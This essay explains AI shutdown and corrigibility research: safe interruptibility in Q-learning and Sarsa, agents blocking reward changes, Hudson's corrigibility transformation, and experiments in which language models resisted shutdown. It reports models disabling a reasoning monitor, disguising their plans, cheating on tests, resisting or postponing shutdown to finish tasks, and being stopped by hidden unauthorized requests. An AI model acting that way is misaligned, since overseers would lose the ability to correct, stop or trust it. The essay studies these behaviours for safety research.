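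Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Many reinforcement learning agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward they will get by taking action a in state s. When an agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, two standard methods update the estimate as follows.

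Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent takes there.

Suppose a robot can take a detour worth 8 or enter a corridor. In the corridor it can drive on, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0. Half the time, someone presses a button that makes it stop. Let α be 0.1, ignore discounting, and suppose the robot currently values entering the corridor at 10.

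| What happens in the corridor | New value under Sarsa | New value under Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives on | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 |
| Someone makes it stop | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 |

If the robot keeps trying the corridor occasionally and its learning rate shrinks over time, Sarsa's estimate settles at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. Under Q-learning, the estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps using the corridor.

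Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also repair Sarsa with a small change to its update, which now uses an action drawn from the robot's own uninterrupted policy, even if someone has just forced the robot to do something else.

Both proofs require the agent to keep exploring. If every press worked and people pressed the button each time the robot entered the corridor, the robot would never drive on and learn that doing so was worth 10. It must therefore ignore some presses at first, and the chance that a press works must rise gradually towards certainty. This is a drawback if the button is meant to prevent accidents during training.

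### Why the result depends on naive planning

The Q-learning robot plans like a naive chooser. It values the corridor as if it will drive on, although half the time it will stop. While the interruptions continue, it earns 5 on average and passes up a detour worth 8. Sarsa is closer to sophisticated choice, since it values the corridor according to what the robot will really do there. (The analogy isn't perfect. A naive chooser's own preferences change, whereas the button simply overrides the robot's choice.)

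Naive planning keeps the robot from interfering with the button. Suppose it could disable the button before entering the corridor, for a penalty of 1.

| Plan | Value to the Q-learning robot | Value to a robot that predicts the interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | 10 | 5 |
| Take the detour | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the button, then enter | 9 | 9 |

The robot that predicts interruptions disables the button, so the result for Q-learning doesn't carry over to an agent that understands interruption and takes it into account when planning. Hudson notes that the approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals.

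How people interrupt also matters. In the proof, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy, so that it looks as if the agent decided to stop. If people instead carry the robot out of the corridor when it tries to drive on, driving on really earns 10 only half the time, and Q-learning also values it at 5. Cutting the power would have much the same effect.

An agent can be very capable and still leave interruptions out of its calculations. Orseau and Armstrong construct an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and prove that it is safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to multiple agents, which should learn how their environment works "without learning the interruption pattern".

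But Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be made safe this easily. They mention policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly according to how much reward it earns. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models. A basic version would favour the detour, as Sarsa does, because the corridor earned 5 on average and the detour earned 8.

They also expected that planned interruptions might need a completely different solution. If people shut the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so.

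### Foreseeing a change of reward function

People can also interfere with an agent's goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists keeping one's goals unchanged as an aim that helps with most other aims, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. The review notes exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it. Whether an agent resists a correction depends on whether its plans take the change of goal into account.

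Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for speed, and tomorrow its developers will start rewarding care instead. Its current reward function gives 10 for each day of fast cleaning and 4 for each day of careful cleaning. The robot can block the switch, but doing so would subtract 1 from its reward.

| Choice | Value if the robot foresees the switch | Value if its plans ignore the switch |
|---|---|---|
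| Allow the switch | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Block the switch | 9 + 10 = 19 | 9 + 10 = 19 |

The robot that foresees the switch blocks it, and would give up as much as 6 to do so. The robot that ignores the switch allows it, because it plans as if it will clean fast tomorrow whatever happens. It can do this even if it knows the switch is coming, as long as its planning method doesn't use that knowledge. If the switch goes ahead, both robots are dynamically inconsistent, like the agent whose programmers replaced UN with US.

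The robot that ignores the switch is easier to correct but, like a compensated agent, it won't spend anything today on equipment it will need afterwards. It may also change its goal by accident. It would overwrite the file that stores its reward function if that saved a little time, because it would still expect to clean fast tomorrow.

Training can turn one robot into the other. Suppose developers reinforce the robot's behaviour according to the total speed reward it collects over both days. Runs in which it blocked the switch earn 19, compared with 14 for runs in which it allowed the switch, so training favours blocking, whether or not the robot ever represents the switch.

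### Rewarding the acceptance of updates

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, first published in October 2025, changes the reward so that training no longer favours resistance. As described earlier, it rewards the agent as if it had refused all updates, with a bonus for accepting them. For a base action a, such as cleaning or blocking the switch first, the new reward is

R(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse),

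R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ,

where Q is the expected total reward under the original goal and δ is the bonus. If the cleaning robot can refuse the switch at no cost, cleaning and refusing is worth 20 and blocking first is worth 19. With a bonus of 0.1, cleaning and accepting is worth 20.1, so the robot does that.

The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before the action has any effects, so rewriting its goal afterwards can't increase the reward. Hudson proves that the transformation gives the agent no incentive to tamper with its goal in this way, even if the agent has mistakenly learned to value the reward itself instead of what the reward was supposed to measure.

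Hudson's proof that the transformation doesn't reduce performance covers only the period until someone first requests an update. It also assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. Hudson expects exceptions to this assumption to improve performance, since people may cooperate more with an agent they can correct.

The transformed agent also lets people override an action halfway through. According to another of Hudson's theorems, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, any goal with this property must reward actions without regard to what actually happens next. (Hudson calls such goals "non-consequentialist", which isn't the opposite of consequentialism in decision trees.)

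These theorems describe an agent that maximizes the transformed reward. To train one, developers need a second output of the network, called a critic, to predict what would happen if the agent refused an update. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the critic can learn about both from data on either. When an update does arrive, the critic needs some other way to learn the value of refusing it.

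#### What the experiments showed

Hudson first trained agents in a grid where they had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting them down. One tile represented the designated channel for shutdown requests, and the other an unauthorized channel. The agents could disable either tile by pressing a button, and could refuse a designated request. Reaching the target earned a reward of 32. The table shows what the agents did about the designated channel in 64 training runs per method, when both tiles started active.

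| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

Agents that couldn't refuse requests mostly learned to stop them from arriving, as the theory predicts. The transformed agents accepted nearly every request they received. But the comparison probably exaggerates the transformation's advantage. An agent offered a reward of 128 for shutting down accepted only 9% of the time when it should have always accepted, so training hadn't found its best policy. Hudson had pretrained all the agents on routes where they refused requests. The transformed agents got a bonus of 8 for every action that accepted updates, even if no request arrived, so they had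 many more chances to unlearn refusing.

In a second grid, agents earned reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agents came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents with a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well, but they often passed up ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit and get updated.

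Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw that they planned to cheat. When Hudson told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described their goal as the transformed version of passing the tests, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, so they hadn't simply become more honest. Because the experiment changed only the prompt, it shows that the models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but not that training would give them that goal.

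### Asking language models to stop

Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to shutdown without first giving them a special goal. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

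Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and 2% of the time when told that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter test, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

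| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied, out of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority, and here is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

The clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. When the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time. Whenever Gemini had failed to comply despite a warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained its behaviour better than a drive to survive.

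A commenter objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning people worry about, and that the instructions had merely outweighed it. Another replied that reasoning this way about an assigned task differs from acquiring a general tendency to stay on. The results fit either description, but they do show that in this setting, the models' response to shutdown depended heavily on which instruction they interpreted as having priority.

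#### Newer models

These models date from 2025. *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, tested seven newer ones by inserting shutdown requests into recorded work on programming tasks. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers).

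The signature check made a large difference. The first two columns of figures below give non-compliance rates on Terminal-Bench. The last shows how often a model with no way to check the source of a request stopped because of an unauthorized one that the researchers had hidden in a file or query result.

| Model | With a signature check | Without one | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
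| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An unverified request to stop does not establish that the model's operator wants it to stop. Gemini usually stopped whether or not the request was genuine, and Qwen often carried on even when it was.

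Doubt about the source doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". (In about 18% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so the rate slightly overstates how often models meant to carry on.)

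Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Other language models, used as judges, easily recognized the tests built from the two benchmarks, but were about as likely to take the SWE-chat tests for real use as they were genuine transcripts. Non-compliance was still rare on SWE-chat, which is some evidence that the low rates don't depend on models recognizing the test.

### Conditional preferences and earlier plans

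These tests provide evidence about conditional preferences. They show whether a model stops when asked, and how this depends on the wording and source of the request and on how much work remains. On SWE-bench, for example, DeepSeek failed to comply 1.6% of the time when the request came at the start of the recorded work and 6.1% of the time when it came near the end, so its preference given a request seems to depend on how close it is to finishing.

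The models sometimes answer the same request differently, so a rate also describes them more accurately than a single preference does. The theorems have no direct equivalent of a model that stops 94% of the time.

Judging dynamic consistency requires a comparison with what the model preferred before the request. An agent that always planned to stop if asked and one whose preference changed when the request arrived would both get a perfect score, although only the first is dynamically consistent. The second might have disabled the request channel if it had been able to. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would also count as fully compliant. On SWE-chat, the models continued sessions that they might not have started, so the recorded work may not reflect any plan of their own.

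The maths experiment comes closer, because the models learned about the shutdown in advance and could tamper with the script. But it doesn't show what they would have chosen before they heard about the shutdown, or whether they would have kept to that choice.

A direct test could use the kind of contract that Savage's businessman might sign before the election. Researchers would let the model commit itself, before any request to stop, to either stopping or carrying on if one arrived. In other runs, they would send the request without first offering the commitment, and compare the choices. If the model reliably committed itself to carrying on but stopped when asked in the runs without the offer, its earlier and later preferences would conflict. The researchers would also have to make sure that the offer didn't change what the model thought its operator wanted. A model that took the offer as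 permission to carry on would have information it lacked in the other runs, so its preferences might still be consistent.
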